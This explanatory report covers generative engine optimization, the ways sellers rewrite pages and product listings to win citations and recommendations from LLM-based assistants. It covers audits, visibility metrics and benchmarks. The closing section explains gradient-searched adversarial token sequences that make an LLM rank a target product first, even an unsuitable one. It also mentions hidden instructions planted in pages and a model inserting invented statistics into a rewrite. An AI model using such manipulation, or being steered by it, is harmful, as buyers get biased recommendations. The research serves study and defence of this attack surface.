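# Generative engine optimization: how sellers write text to win recommendations from language models

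## How a language-model assistant chooses what to recommend

Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of editing or placing text so that assistants built on large language models show, cite or recommend a particular product or page more prominently. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues coined the name in a paper of November 2023. These assistants, which research papers also call "generative engines", are search or shopping services in which a language model reads text fetched from the web or a product catalogue and writes an answer from it. Examples include ChatGPT, Perplexity, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews above Google's ordinary search results. Much of the text they read comes from companies that gain if the answer favours them. Such a company is the vendor, and the product or page it wants to promote is the target.

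Shoppers increasingly reach online shops through assistants. On Cyber Monday 2026, clicks from AI services to US retail sites were 91% higher than a year earlier, according to the Adobe Analytics figures in Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026). These visitors also brought in 103% more revenue per visit than other visitors. etailment's *US-Cyber-Week* (2026), a German trade report on the same data, puts the growth in AI traffic over two years at 1,373%. But Adobe did not say what share of all visits came from AI services, and it sells a GEO product. People who click through after a long exchange with an assistant may also have nearly made up their minds, which would raise the purchase rate whatever the assistant's influence. Clicks also miss some of that influence. The consultant Aleyda Solis points out, in a Wall Street Journal column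 that Mint carried in January 2026, that a buyer may take a recommendation from ChatGPT and then look the product up on Amazon, and nobody records the referral.

### From the question to the answer

A buyer might ask an assistant which running shoes suit a beginner. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, treats what happens next as a chain of steps, each partly random.

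The assistant either runs a search or answers from what its model learned in training. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 249 questions about capital cities, with search optional. The model answered them all correctly without searching. On topics that were trending that day, the same setup retrieved a median of five or more links. Google's AI Overviews also appear for only some queries. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, found that Google produced an Overview for 51.5% of a representative sample of real queries, but for only 17.4% of bare product keywords such as "star lamp projector galaxy". Queries phrased as questions triggered Overviews more often. The vendor controls none of the text that determines whether the assistant searches, and cannot see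 the conversation. If the assistant does not search, nothing the vendor has published since the model's training can affect the answer.

If the assistant does search, it next retrieves candidate pages or product records. It usually writes its own queries rather than searching for the buyer's words, and it often writes several at once, which Google calls query fan-out. *Explaining GEO* (Rijo, 2026) reports an analysis of 5 million such queries by the firm Peec AI, in which ChatGPT issued 2.1 queries per prompt and Grok, xAI's assistant, issued 6.8. ChatGPT added the word "best" to about 15% of its queries. *Explaining GEO* also reports a much smaller study of 27 ChatGPT conversations, in 21 of which the first search named a brand that the user had never typed. Brands named in the model's queries appeared in the answer 68.9% of the time, against 2.1% for brands that the search turned up but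 the query had not named. Famous brands would probably appear often in both queries and answers anyway, so the gap does not show that the query caused the mention. It does suggest that a vendor's chances depend partly on what the model already associates with the product category.

Vendors control a good deal of the text available for retrieval. They write their own pages and decide whether an assistant's crawler, the program that collects pages for its index, may read them. As Rijo explains, a site that blocks OpenAI's search crawler drops out of ChatGPT's search summaries, and Google requires that a page be in its index and eligible to appear with a snippet. Product data provides a second channel for shopping. According to OpenAI's *Powering product discovery in ChatGPT*, data from merchants on the Shopify platform reaches ChatGPT automatically through Shopify's catalogue, and large retailers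 such as Target and Best Buy have connected to OpenAI's commerce protocol. OpenAI says its shopping results are not ads. When they launched in 2025, Search Engine Land reported from OpenAI's documentation that ChatGPT selects products using the price, product description, reviews, and the buyer's question, saved memories and custom instructions. Vendors set the price and write the description, but not the independent reviews or the articles on other sites. Some vendors pay for such articles.

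The assistant then puts the candidate texts in order. A language model can do this by comparing them with the question, and is called a ranker when it does. The top candidates go into the context, the retrieved text the model can read as it writes. A page left out of the context cannot contribute to the answer, however well written it is. A vendor whose page is included appears alongside its rivals, and can neither choose which other pages appear nor see the ranker's scores. Martinez describes an experiment by Vishwakarma and colleagues with 252,000 trials on six models, with two documents in the context in each trial. Relevance to the question and position in the context had the most effect on which source the model cited first.

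Finally, the model writes the recommendation and attaches citations. Most retrieved pages are not cited. In a set of 3,554 pages, Rijo reports that 3.1% were. A citation also differs from a recommendation, since an assistant can name a brand without citing any page about it, or cite a vendor's page while recommending a rival. This last step is the one vendors can observe, because anyone can ask an assistant a question and read the answer. Companies such as Profound, Peec AI and Semrush ask fixed sets of questions for clients and count how often a brand appears. A brand's or source's prominence in answers is generally called visibility. Martinez finds that the literature uses the term for at least nine different quantities, from the presence of a name to clicks and revenue, so a percentage gain in "visibility" means little unless one knows which quantity the researchers measured.

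### How this differs from search engine optimization

Search engine optimization (SEO), the older practice of raising a page's position in a list of links, overlaps with generative engine optimization at the retrieval step. Google told the Wall Street Journal that the AI features in its search rely on its core ranking systems, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT uses its own index along with Bing and licensed data providers. A vendor whose pages ordinary search engines cannot find is therefore at a disadvantage in both search rankings and assistants' recommendations.

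Search engines and assistants treat pages differently after retrieving them. On a search engine, a page that slips from third place to sixth is still on the list, and the buyer can still read its own words in the snippet. An assistant either uses a page or leaves it out, and its model rewrites whatever it uses. Disagreement among the sources tends to disappear in the process. Kirsten and colleagues collected questions that allow only the answers yes, no or mixed, and found that Google's top ten results all agreed for just 16% of them, while an assistant gave a single answer to each.

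SEO practitioners also have more data to work with. Google Search Console shows site owners which searches lead to their pages and how many people make those searches. *Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) states that language-model providers offer no equivalent. Microsoft's Bing is now a partial exception. Rijo reports that since February 2026 it has offered a preview of a dashboard with citation counts and the queries that its AI systems used to fetch pages, though the dashboard covers only Microsoft's systems.

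### The probability of a citation

For a page to earn a citation, the assistant has to search, the search has to retrieve the page, and the model has to cite it. Martinez writes this as an identity:

P(cited) = P(search is used) × P(retrieved, given search) × P(cited, given retrieved)

Schulte and colleagues provide a rough value for the first term, the probability of a search. When they gave ChatGPT the same prompts repeatedly, 57.8% of the runs returned no citations, which they attribute to ChatGPT not having searched. That leaves a search probability of about 0.4. Their prompts included many general questions, such as the difference between a notebook and a laptop, so the share could be quite different for other prompts. If, for illustration, one search in ten retrieves a certain shop's page, and the model cites that page in one of every five answers for which it is retrieved, the probability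 of a citation is 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 8 answers in every 1,000.

If the shop rewrites its page and the model cites it 30% of the time instead of 20%, an experiment on the last step alone would record a 50% gain. The overall probability also rises by 50%, from 0.008 to 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.012, but the shop is cited in only four more answers per 1,000. Even if the model cited the page every time it had the page available, the shop would be cited in only 40 answers per 1,000, because the first two terms limit the overall probability to 0.04.

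A rewrite can also raise one term and lower another. If the new wording cuts the share of searches that retrieve the page from 10% to 6%, the product becomes 0.4 × 0.06 × 0.3 = 0.0072, and the shop ends up slightly worse off than before. Something like this happened in SAGEO Arena, a test system that Kim and colleagues built with 171,003 documents and 2,700 queries. Rewriting the body text of pages to win citations cut their presence among the top 20 retrieved documents by about 9% and their presence in the top 10 after reranking by 16%. Final citations fell by 6%. The losses on a commercial service might be larger or smaller. Many GEO experiments skip retrieval and give the edited text straight to the model, so their percentages estimate the change in the last step only. *Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for common evaluation standards, treats the two setups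 as different test conditions for this reason.

The identity covers citations, so it leaves out recommendations that a model makes from its training without searching. Newcomers seem to benefit little from these. Martinez cites a preprint by Sharma on 112 startups, in which ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of the products when the question named them but mentioned them in only 3.32% of queries about their product category. For Perplexity the figures were 94.3% and 8.29%.

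### How far assistants depart from ordinary search results

Two large audits suggest that assistants do not simply summarise the first page of search results, so a vendor may need more than SEO. In one, Grossman and colleagues ran 11,500 queries on 7 and 8 December 2025 and compared the first page of Google's ordinary results with the sources used by AI Overviews and by Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of sources two lists share divided by the number of distinct sources across both. It ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical lists). The average between AI Overviews and ordinary results was 0.18, about the same as two lists of ten that share three entries. For product keywords it was 0.08, or one or two shared entries.

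Kirsten and colleagues ran 4,706 queries in September 2025 and compared the domains in Google's AI Overviews with those in its top 100 ordinary results. On average, 53% of the domains in an AI Overview were missing from the top 10 ordinary results, and 27% were missing from the top 100. These findings seem to conflict with Google's statement that its AI features rely on its core ranking systems. Query fan-out may explain the difference, since a page that ranks badly for the buyer's query can rank well for one the model wrote, but neither audit could observe the model's queries.

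Low overlap also occurs between ordinary search engines. For 100 of their queries, Grossman and colleagues found less overlap between Google's ordinary results and Bing's (0.14) than between Google's ordinary results and its AI Overviews (0.23), on a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list. Vendors could mostly ignore Bing because few people used it, but they are less likely to ignore an answer that Google shows above its own links.

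### How much an answer changes between runs

Schulte and colleagues tracked ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity from 24 January to 20 March 2026. They sent eight German-language prompts in each of four areas (telecommunications, property sales, sporting goods and consumer electronics) from servers in Switzerland. The sources cited for the same prompt had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.34 to 0.42 from one day to the next, depending on the area. If the two lists are equally long, somewhat more than half of one day's sources return the next day. The brands named in the answers were steadier, at 0.45 to 0.59, in the three areas where answers regularly named any.

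Some of this movement could have come from daily changes in the web and in search indexes rather than from the assistants. To check, the researchers repeated each prompt up to ten times and compared only runs within 24 hours of each other, leaving out runs without citations. The similarity of sources was 0.32 to 0.43, nearly the same as before, so most of the variation seems to come from the assistants themselves. A second audit, *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), found similar medians for repeated runs, but the two audits differ on which assistant is most consistent. Schulte and colleagues measured 0.51 for Gemini and 0.28 for Perplexity, while the second audit gives about 0.30 for Gemini and 0.50 for Perplexity. A vendor should probably not rely on either ordering.

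AI Overviews looked more stable than this in the tests by Grossman and colleagues. Two simultaneous runs of the same query had a similarity of 0.66, compared with 0.78 for ordinary Google results. When the researchers replaced "what is" with "what's", or added a question mark, the rank-weighted overlap of an Overview's sources fell by 29% relative to repeating the identical query, compared with 14% for ordinary results. The gap was wider over longer periods. Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months and found that the overlap in pages was 18% for AI Overviews and 45% for ordinary results. The topics covered stayed much the same, so a buyer might notice little even as the vendors behind the answer changed. Conclusions could also change. On their yes-or-no questions, between 9% and 27% of answers flipped within five minutes, depending on the assistant, even though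 the researchers set the model's randomness to zero wherever they could control it.

This variation makes it hard for a vendor to tell whether an edit has worked, because one query before the edit and one after it can differ by chance alone. Schulte and colleagues recommend running each prompt at least seven times a day to track brands and eight times to track sources. They estimate that seven runs bring the standard error of a brand's appearance rate below 0.10. Martinez cautions that this estimate comes from a small set of Swiss queries and at most ten repetitions. It also looks optimistic for the brands with the most to gain. If a brand appears in about half of all answers, seven independent runs give a standard error of 0.19, and reaching 0.10 takes 25 runs.

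## Rewriting a page in ordinary language

A vendor that wants an assistant to favour its page can start by rewriting the page in ordinary language, with no text addressed to the model. The rewrite might add a statistic, quote an expert or simplify the sentences. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) reported the first experiment on such edits. Many later studies reuse its test questions, its measure of visibility, or both.

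### The first experiment

Aggarwal and colleagues collected 10,000 questions from nine sources, including real Bing and Google queries, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and essay questions from All Souls College, Oxford. They named the collection GEO-bench, but an unrelated 2026 benchmark of ranking-manipulation methods has almost the same name, so "the GEO query set" is safer. Only about 10% of the questions concern a purchase or other transaction. Most of the rest ask for information.

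For each question, the researchers gave the text of Google's top five results to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and told it to write an answer with a citation after every sentence. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had GPT-3.5 rewrite it in one of nine styles, and generated the answer again with the other four pages unchanged. To reduce the effect of chance, they sampled five answers each time and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The experiment used 1,000 questions held back for testing.

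Four of the styles add material to the page: statistics, quotations from credible sources, citations of such sources, or extra keywords from the question. The other five reword the page to make it more fluent, simpler, more authoritative, more technical or richer in unusual words.

### Position-adjusted word count

An answer written by an assistant has no numbered list of results, so the researchers needed a new way to measure a page's prominence. Their main measure, position-adjusted word count, is the share of the answer's words that a source accounts for, with later sentences counted for less:

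score of source c = [ sum, over the sentences citing c, of (words in the sentence) × e^(−position / n) ] ÷ (words in the whole answer)

Here n is the number of sentences in the answer, and position is a sentence's place in it. If a sentence cites several sources, each source gets an equal share of its words. The researchers then scale the scores so that they add up to 100% across all the sources in an answer.

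Suppose a buyer asks which running shoes suit a beginner, and the assistant replies in four sentences that cite three pages, A, B and C.

| Sentence | Words | Pages cited | Weight | Weighted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | A | 0.779 | A 15.6 |
| 2 | 10 | B | 0.607 | B 6.1 |
| 3 | 20 | B and C | 0.472 | B 4.7, C 4.7 |
| 4 | 10 | C | 0.368 | C 3.7 |

The totals are 15.6 for A, 10.8 for B and 8.4 for C. Dividing them by the answer's 60 words and scaling the results to total 100% gives A 44.8% of the visibility, B 31.0% and C 24.2%, although each page accounts for 20 words.

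Suppose the owner of page C adds a test result, and the model's last sentence grows from 10 words to 20 to include it. C's share rises to 31.4%, a relative gain of 30%. A's share falls to 40.5%, even though the model uses A's page exactly as before, because the shares always add up to 100%.

The discount for later sentences is fairly mild, since even in a long answer the last sentence counts for more than a third as much as the first. Aggarwal and colleagues based the discount on studies of how often people click on results further down a search page. Martinez points out that they ran no user study to check whether people read an assistant's answer the same way.

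The researchers' second measure was subjective impression, for which GPT-3.5 graded each citation on seven qualities, such as relevance, influence and the likelihood of a click. GPT-3.5 also rewrote the pages and wrote the answers, so the results could favour text that suits that particular model.

### What the nine styles achieved

An unedited page had an average position-adjusted word count of 19.3%, close to the 20% it would have if the five pages shared the answer equally. Adding quotations raised the average to 27.2%, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2%. Keyword stuffing, an old search engine optimization trick, lowered it to 17.7%. An authoritative tone raised it only to 21.3%, which the researchers took as a sign that the model was already fairly resistant to confident wording.

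The best style depended on the topic. Statistics worked best for questions about law and government, and quotations for questions about people and society. In a smaller test of 200 questions, combining fluent writing with added statistics beat any style used alone by more than 5.5%.

Martinez notes that the method did not strongly require added statistics and references to be true. In one example, GPT-3.5 inserted a "70% increase in robotic involvement" over the last decade into a page about robots and work, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. A vendor could use the same method with real test data, but the experiment cannot show whether true additions work as well as invented ones.

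Aggarwal and colleagues also rewrote all five pages at once and sorted the results by each page's original Google rank. With added citations, the fifth-ranked page gained 115% on average and the top-ranked page lost 30%. Adding quotations or statistics had similar effects. They concluded that GEO could help small websites compete with large ones. This may be true of pages that already reach the top five, but a small site's usual problem is getting that far. A fifth-ranked page probably also starts with a small share of the answer, which makes a large percentage gain easier. C-SEO Bench, a 2025 benchmark, tests this kind of competition more systematically.

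### What "up to 40%" means

According to the paper's abstract, GEO can boost visibility by up to 40%, a figure marketers often repeat. It comes from the best of the nine styles, which raised visibility from 19.3% to 27.2%. That is a relative gain of 41%, but an absolute gain of 7.9 percentage points. If we ignore the discount for position, 7.9 points is about 16 extra words in a 200-word answer.

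Martinez warns against taking the figure to mean 40% more readers or a 40% higher chance of retrieval. The model already had every page in the experiment, so the researchers could not measure whether an edit helped an assistant find the page. They also did not observe clicks or purchases.

They also tested a commercial assistant, Perplexity, but with the same limitation. They could not choose which web pages Perplexity read, so they uploaded the texts as files and told it to answer only from those. On 200 questions, adding quotations raised position-adjusted word count from 24.1% to 29.1%, and adding statistics raised it to 26.2%. The two measures sometimes moved in opposite directions, so the better style for a vendor depends on the measure. Keyword stuffing lowered position-adjusted word count to 21.9% but raised subjective impression from 24.7 to 28.1. Adding citations raised position-adjusted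 word count to 26.8% but lowered subjective impression to 19.0.

### The same styles on newer models

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and later researchers have rerun the nine styles on newer models as baselines for their own methods. Wu, Zhong and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025). Yuan, Sun and colleagues used Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 in *AgenticGEO* (2026). The table shows position-adjusted word count, in percent, on the GEO query set. The columns are not perfectly comparable, partly because Wu and colleagues took their pages from a web archive instead of Google's top five results.

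| Style | GPT-3.5 (Aggarwal and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Wu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-32B (Yuan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited page | 19.3 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| Quotations | 27.2 | 23.1 | 23.8 |
| Statistics | 25.2 | 19.9 | 22.3 |
| Fluent writing | 24.7 | 23.7 | 20.7 |
| Citations | 24.6 | 21.5 | 22.5 |
| Technical terms | 22.7 | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| Simple language | 22.0 | 20.9 | 20.1 |
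| Authoritative tone | 21.3 | 22.1 | 20.6 |
| Unusual words | 20.5 | 19.2 | 17.8 |
| Keyword stuffing | 17.7 | 18.1 | 20.7 |

The gain from quotations falls from 41% on GPT-3.5 to about 18% on both Gemini and Qwen. The gain from statistics nearly disappears on Gemini.

In *From Experience to Skill*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested even newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen-3 Max. On their own measure of word-level visibility, where an unedited page scores 1.00, the nine styles scored between 0.66 and 1.65. Fluent writing, which had raised visibility by 28% on GPT-3.5, scored below 1.00 in every test. Quotations were the only style that scored above 1.00 in every test, though in one test on Gemini 3 Pro the gain was only 3%. A seller following the 2023 advice today would probably gain some visibility from quotations but could easily lose visibility by using the other styles.

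### Recipes for product listings

Product descriptions differ from the informational pages in the GEO query set, and a shopping assistant often returns a ranked list. *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for this setting. The researchers took 13,746 requests for product advice from a Reddit forum about durable goods, had language models rewrite them as questions to a shopping assistant, and paired each with ten Amazon listings. One person wanted a toaster that was noticeably better than a $25 one and would not throw the toast on the floor.

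A language model ranked the ten listings, a second model rewrote one of them, and the first model ranked all ten again. The researchers measured how many places the rewritten listing moved up, averaged over 2,000 requests. The rewriting model could not see the buyer's request, as a real vendor could not, and had to stick to the facts in the listing.

They first asked a chatbot, in one sentence, to make the description rank higher, as a busy vendor might. The result depended on the chatbot. Averaged over five ranking models, rewrites by Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved a product up 0.57 places, those by GPT-5 moved it up 0.56, and those by GPT-4o-mini moved it down 0.36. The result also depended on the ranking model. Claude's rewrites gained 1.12 places when Llama 4 Maverick did the ranking and lost 0.20 when GPT-5 did. Longer descriptions did no better than shorter ones.

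Bagga and colleagues then wrote fifteen more detailed recipes, many of them based on earlier GEO advice. Four did as well as the one-sentence request or slightly better. The best told the model to format the description like a language model's own output, and it gained only 0.14 places. Adding a list of frequently asked questions gained 0.05. The other eleven did worse, including a creative short story that the researchers had expected to fail. All fifteen used GPT-4.1 as the rewriter, which was the second-weakest of the seven chatbots in the first test, so a stronger model might get better results with the same recipes.

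The researchers got better results by letting a model improve the recipe through trial and error:

1. They rewrote a batch of listings with the current recipe and recorded the change in rank on each ranking model.
2. They added these results to a running history of all earlier attempts.
3. Another language model read the history and proposed a new recipe, aiming to help on the ranking model where results were worst without hurting the best.
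4. They repeated the process and kept the recipe that did best on separate validation requests.

The optimized recipes beat all fifteen handwritten ones by a substantial margin. The process also produced similar instructions from different starting recipes, which suggests that the ranking models share some preferences. To check whether the gains came from manipulation, Bagga and colleagues told the ranking models to flag descriptions that looked misleading. With this instruction, the models penalized overt manipulation, and the optimized recipes tended towards ordinary prose.

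### Learning an engine's preferences

The recipe search in E-GEO needs only the final ranks. AutoGEO, built by Wu and colleagues, also tries to explain why a model used some pages heavily in its answer and ignored others. For each question, it finds the two retrieved pages with the largest difference in visibility. A language model explains the difference, and another step condenses the explanation into a short observation. AutoGEO merges tens of thousands of these observations in stages and filters the result into a list of rules. One rule is to cover the topic comprehensively. Another, specific to commercial questions, is to provide step-by-step instructions or clear recommendations.

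Wu and colleagues used the rules in two ways. In the simpler version, they put the rules in a prompt and asked a large model to rewrite the page. They also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to do the rewriting more cheaply. They first trained it to imitate rewrites by Gemini 2.5 Pro, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and learns from a score. The score combined the gain in visibility, the share of rules the rewrite followed, and how well it kept the original page's key points. Running the small model costs less than 1% as much as prompting the large one.

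When Gemini wrote the answers, the prompted version raised position-adjusted word count on the GEO query set from 19.4% to 34.9%, while the best of the nine fixed styles reached 23.7%. On a set of commercial questions, it raised the measure from 18.3% to 34.1%. The gains were much smaller when Claude 3 Haiku wrote the answers, with commercial pages rising from 20.7% to 23.5%.

The rules varied more by type of question than by model. For research questions, the rules learned from Gemini, GPT and Claude overlapped by 79% to 84%. On Gemini, the rules for commercial questions overlapped by only 35% to 40% with the rules for the two general sets of questions. A vendor may therefore lose more by applying general GEO advice to a product page than by tuning the page for the wrong assistant.

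Earlier GEO studies mostly measured what the vendor gained. Wu and colleagues also scored the quality of the answers, since a rewrite could make a page more visible but give the buyer a worse answer. They concluded that AutoGEO preserves quality, and their results on Gemini largely support this. Rewriting pages made answers to research questions slightly clearer and more insightful, while planting hidden instructions in a page made them slightly worse on both counts.

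But when Claude answered research questions, precision, one of two measures of how faithful an answer was to its sources, fell from 96.5% to 85.0%. When GPT answered commercial questions, precision improved but the clarity score fell from 66.1 to 54.5. The effect on the buyer seems to depend on which model writes the answer, and an average over models would hide this. Higher scores for clarity and insight also do not show that the answer recommended the right product.

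### Choosing a strategy for each page

One list of rules may not suit every page. Yuan and colleagues tried all nine original styles on pages from the GEO query set, and for nearly half the pages, none worked. Their system, AgenticGEO, keeps a large, varied collection of rewriting strategies and chooses from it for each page.

The collection of strategies, called an archive, is organized like a grid. Each cell holds strategies of one kind, such as an assertive tone combined with bullet points. A language model produces new strategies by altering existing ones, for example by changing the tone or adding a word limit. A new strategy enters the archive if it scores higher than the one already in its cell or differs enough from everything in the archive. Strategies therefore compete mainly with similar ones, and the archive keeps unusual strategies that may suit only a few pages.

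Testing every candidate on a real assistant would be slow and expensive, so the researchers trained a small model, the critic, to predict how much a given strategy would help a given page. In each round:

1. The system generates new candidate strategies.
2. The critic scores them, and the system selects the highest-scoring ones plus a few at random.
3. The answer-writing model tests the selected strategies.
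4. The critic and the strategy generator learn from the results.

The system reached 98% of its best score with about 41% of the available test results. Once trained, it can rewrite a new page without querying the assistant. The critic picks a strategy, a language model applies it, and the process repeats up to three times.

On Qwen2.5-32B, AgenticGEO raised position-adjusted word count from 20.2% to 25.5% on the GEO query set and from 18.0% to 26.6% on Amazon product pages, which it had not been trained on. Yuan and colleagues also ran AutoGEO, which reached 23.7% on the GEO query set, about the same as simply adding quotations (23.8%). That was a 17% gain for AutoGEO, compared with 80% in its own developers' test on Gemini. The different models and pages could explain part of the gap. Researchers may also put less work into tuning a competitor's system than their own.

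Wu, Mao and colleagues report even larger gains for MAGEO, a system in which several language-model agents plan, edit and check a rewrite, and save successful edits for reuse. On their measure, where an unedited page scores 1.00, MAGEO scored between 3.84 and 5.30. Without the saved edits, its score on GPT-5.2 fell from 4.52 to 1.41, barely above the 1.33 for added quotations. The gains are larger partly because the test was easier. For their own benchmark, the researchers chose the target page first and then had a model write a question that the page could answer, so the page was always relevant.

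Some of these systems also use information that vendors lack. AgenticGEO's rewriter is given the buyer's question, while a vendor has to publish one page for everyone. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (Ramakrishna and Andreopoulos, 2026) describes a method that doesn't use the question. It extracts the facts in a page, looks up related concepts in a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts), and adds short passages on those the page leaves out. This raised the objective measures of visibility by up to 15.9%, much less than the largest gains above. The model and pages differ from those in the other studies, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much knowing the question helps, but the smaller gain may be closer to what a vendor can expect.

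### Which features earn the first citation

A learned rewrite changes many things at once, so it is hard to tell which changes had an effect. In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), of the software company Sprinklr, tested features one at a time. They started from 100 product reviews in 50 categories and replaced all brand names with invented ones, so that brand familiarity could not affect the results. They then used GPT-4o to write pairs of reviews that differed in a single feature, such as whether the review gave the price. A model read both versions and answered a question, and the researchers recorded which version it cited first.

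The researchers tested eighteen features on six models. For each of seventeen features, they used 80 pairs, three wordings of the question, both orders of the two versions and five repetitions, which made 2,400 trials per model. The eighteenth feature was the order itself, which took 1,200 trials per model. The total was 42,000 trials per model and 252,000 across all six.

The table gives odds ratios for twelve of the features. An odds ratio of 5 means a model cited the first version ahead of the second about five times as often as the reverse. A value above 10,000 means the model almost always cited the first version ahead of the second.

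| Comparison | Odds ratio, lowest to highest of six models |
|---|---|
| Listed first or second | 1,795 to above 10,000 |
| On topic or off topic | 221 to above 10,000 |
| Dated 2026 or 2019 | 14 to above 10,000 |
| Specifications or none | 8.6 to above 10,000 |
| Price or no price | 6.3 to above 10,000 |
| Question's key terms present or missing | 6.0 to 40 |
| Deep or shallow coverage | 4.0 to above 10,000 |
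| Confident or hedged wording | 2.7 to 754 |
| Evidence for claims or none | 2.1 to above 10,000 |
| Comparisons with other products or none | 1.6 to 7.5 |
| Neutral or promotional tone | 1.3 to 362 |
| Organised sections or dense paragraphs | 0.8 to 1.7 |

Vishwakarma and colleagues call topic, position, price and date "gatekeepers" and state that all four had odds ratios above 100 on all six models. Their figures support this only for topic and position. On the three OpenAI models, the ratio for price was between 6 and 31. Price still had a clear effect on every model, and a vendor that writes "contact us for pricing" could easily list a price instead.

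A review dated 2026 almost always beat one dated 2019 on most of the models, but an undated review beat the 2019 one by a ratio of only 1.3 to 2.3. The models seem to penalise an old date mainly when there is a newer one to compare it with. The researchers list updating timestamps as a quick win, but a vendor could do that without changing anything else on the page, which would leave the buyer no better informed.

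Many of the comparisons set a normal review against a damaged one. In the hedged version of one review, a vacuum cleaner "might possibly deliver cleaning". Few vendors write like this, so the high ratios for confident wording show how much a page loses by being very vague. A page that is already clear may gain little from sounding more confident, which may be why an authoritative tone did so little in the original GEO experiment. Real assistants also read more than two pages at a time, and the effect of any one feature could differ with more competitors.

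*What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026), an observational study of two million citations by commercial assistants to ten thousand pages, found that how often assistants cited a page correlated most strongly with how closely it matched the user's prompt. The best-matching passage was typically about a third of the way down the page.

In the same study, faster pages received fewer citations overall, because big brands have slow pages and many citations. Among pages on the same site, the effect of speed nearly disappeared or reversed. Most simple on-page features also had weaker effects within a site, so some features that seem to win citations in observational data may just be common on the websites of well-known brands.

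### When the assistant has to find the page first

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers fixed the set of pages before anyone edited them. Ramakrishna and Andreopoulos describe this as the standard way to compare GEO methods, because it separates the effect of an edit from changes in search results.

*SAGEO Arena* (2026), the full-pipeline test by Kim and colleagues described earlier, found that rewritten pages did worse at every stage. It concludes that results from existing benchmarks do not readily carry over to realistic settings, and that vendors need to optimize for each stage separately.

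These losses are compatible with the gains in fixed-page experiments. Presence in the top 10 after reranking fell by 16%, but citations fell by only 6%. If these are relative changes and the model can cite only pages in the top 10, the citation rate among those pages rose by about 12% (0.94 ÷ 0.84 = 1.12). A fixed-page experiment would have measured only this gain. Some of it could be a selection effect, because the pages that stayed in the top 10 may have been stronger to begin with.

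Aggarwal and colleagues did not test how their edits affected search rankings. They expected little effect, because the edits don't change a site's domain name or incoming links. But search systems also match a page's text against the query. A rewrite that replaces buyers' likely search terms with quotations and polished prose could make the page a weaker match, even if the model would choose the new version when given both. A vendor can check for this by running its buyers' likely questions through an ordinary search engine before and after the edit, although assistants usually write their own queries, which may differ from those questions.

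## Adding token sequences optimized against the model

A vendor can also use a program to search for any string of characters, readable or not, that moves its product up the list. Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) tested this on product recommendations in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* and called the result a strategic text sequence. It consists of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process and generate, and often looks like gibberish to a person. The search requires white-box access, which means access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

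### The coffee-machine experiment

Kumar and Lakkaraju invented ten coffee machines and wrote a record for each, with fields such as name, description, price, customer rating and capacity. They put the records into a prompt for Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023. The prompt began with an instruction to give a numbered list of recommendations and ended with a request for an affordable coffee machine. They then added a token sequence to one field of one record and left the other nine unchanged.

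They chose two targets. ColdBrew Master cost $199, and Llama 2 almost never recommended it to a buyer who wanted something affordable. QuickBrew Express cost $89 and usually came second. The first target tests whether a sequence can promote a product that doesn't fit the request. But a buyer looking for a cheap machine might not pay $199 even for the top recommendation, so the second target is closer to what a vendor would want.

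The search tries to make the model's answer begin with "1." and the target's name. It uses a loss, here the cross-entropy, to measure how unlikely that opening is:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₘ)

Here p₁ is the probability the model assigns to the first token of the opening, p₂ is the probability of the second token given the first, and so on through all m tokens. If the opening had three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the model would produce it 36% of the time, and the loss would be 1.02. Raising the first probability to 0.9 would increase the chance to 65% and cut the loss to 0.43. The optimization changes only the added text, not the model's weights.

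### How a gradient guides the search

A sequence of 30 tokens, with a vocabulary of 32,000, can be changed by a single token in nearly a million ways. Running the model on each of them would take far too long, but the gradient gives a rough estimate of the effect of every change at once.

A model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, often thousands of them. The gradient at a given position shows how the loss would change if each number in that position's vector rose slightly. The estimated effect of replacing a token is:

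estimated change in loss = (new token's vector − old token's vector) · gradient

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, with a gradient of (2, −1) and a current token vector of (0.1, 0.2). Switching to a token at (−0.3, 0.4) would change the vector by (−0.4, 0.2), so the estimate is 2 × (−0.4) + (−1) × 0.2 = −1.0. For a token at (−0.1, 0.1), the estimate is −0.3.

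These estimates can be wrong because the gradient describes the effect of small changes, and replacing a token is a large change. The program therefore uses them only to shortlist tokens, then runs the model on candidates from the shortlist to measure their actual losses. If the first token above raised the loss by 0.1 and the second lowered it by 0.2, the program would keep the second.

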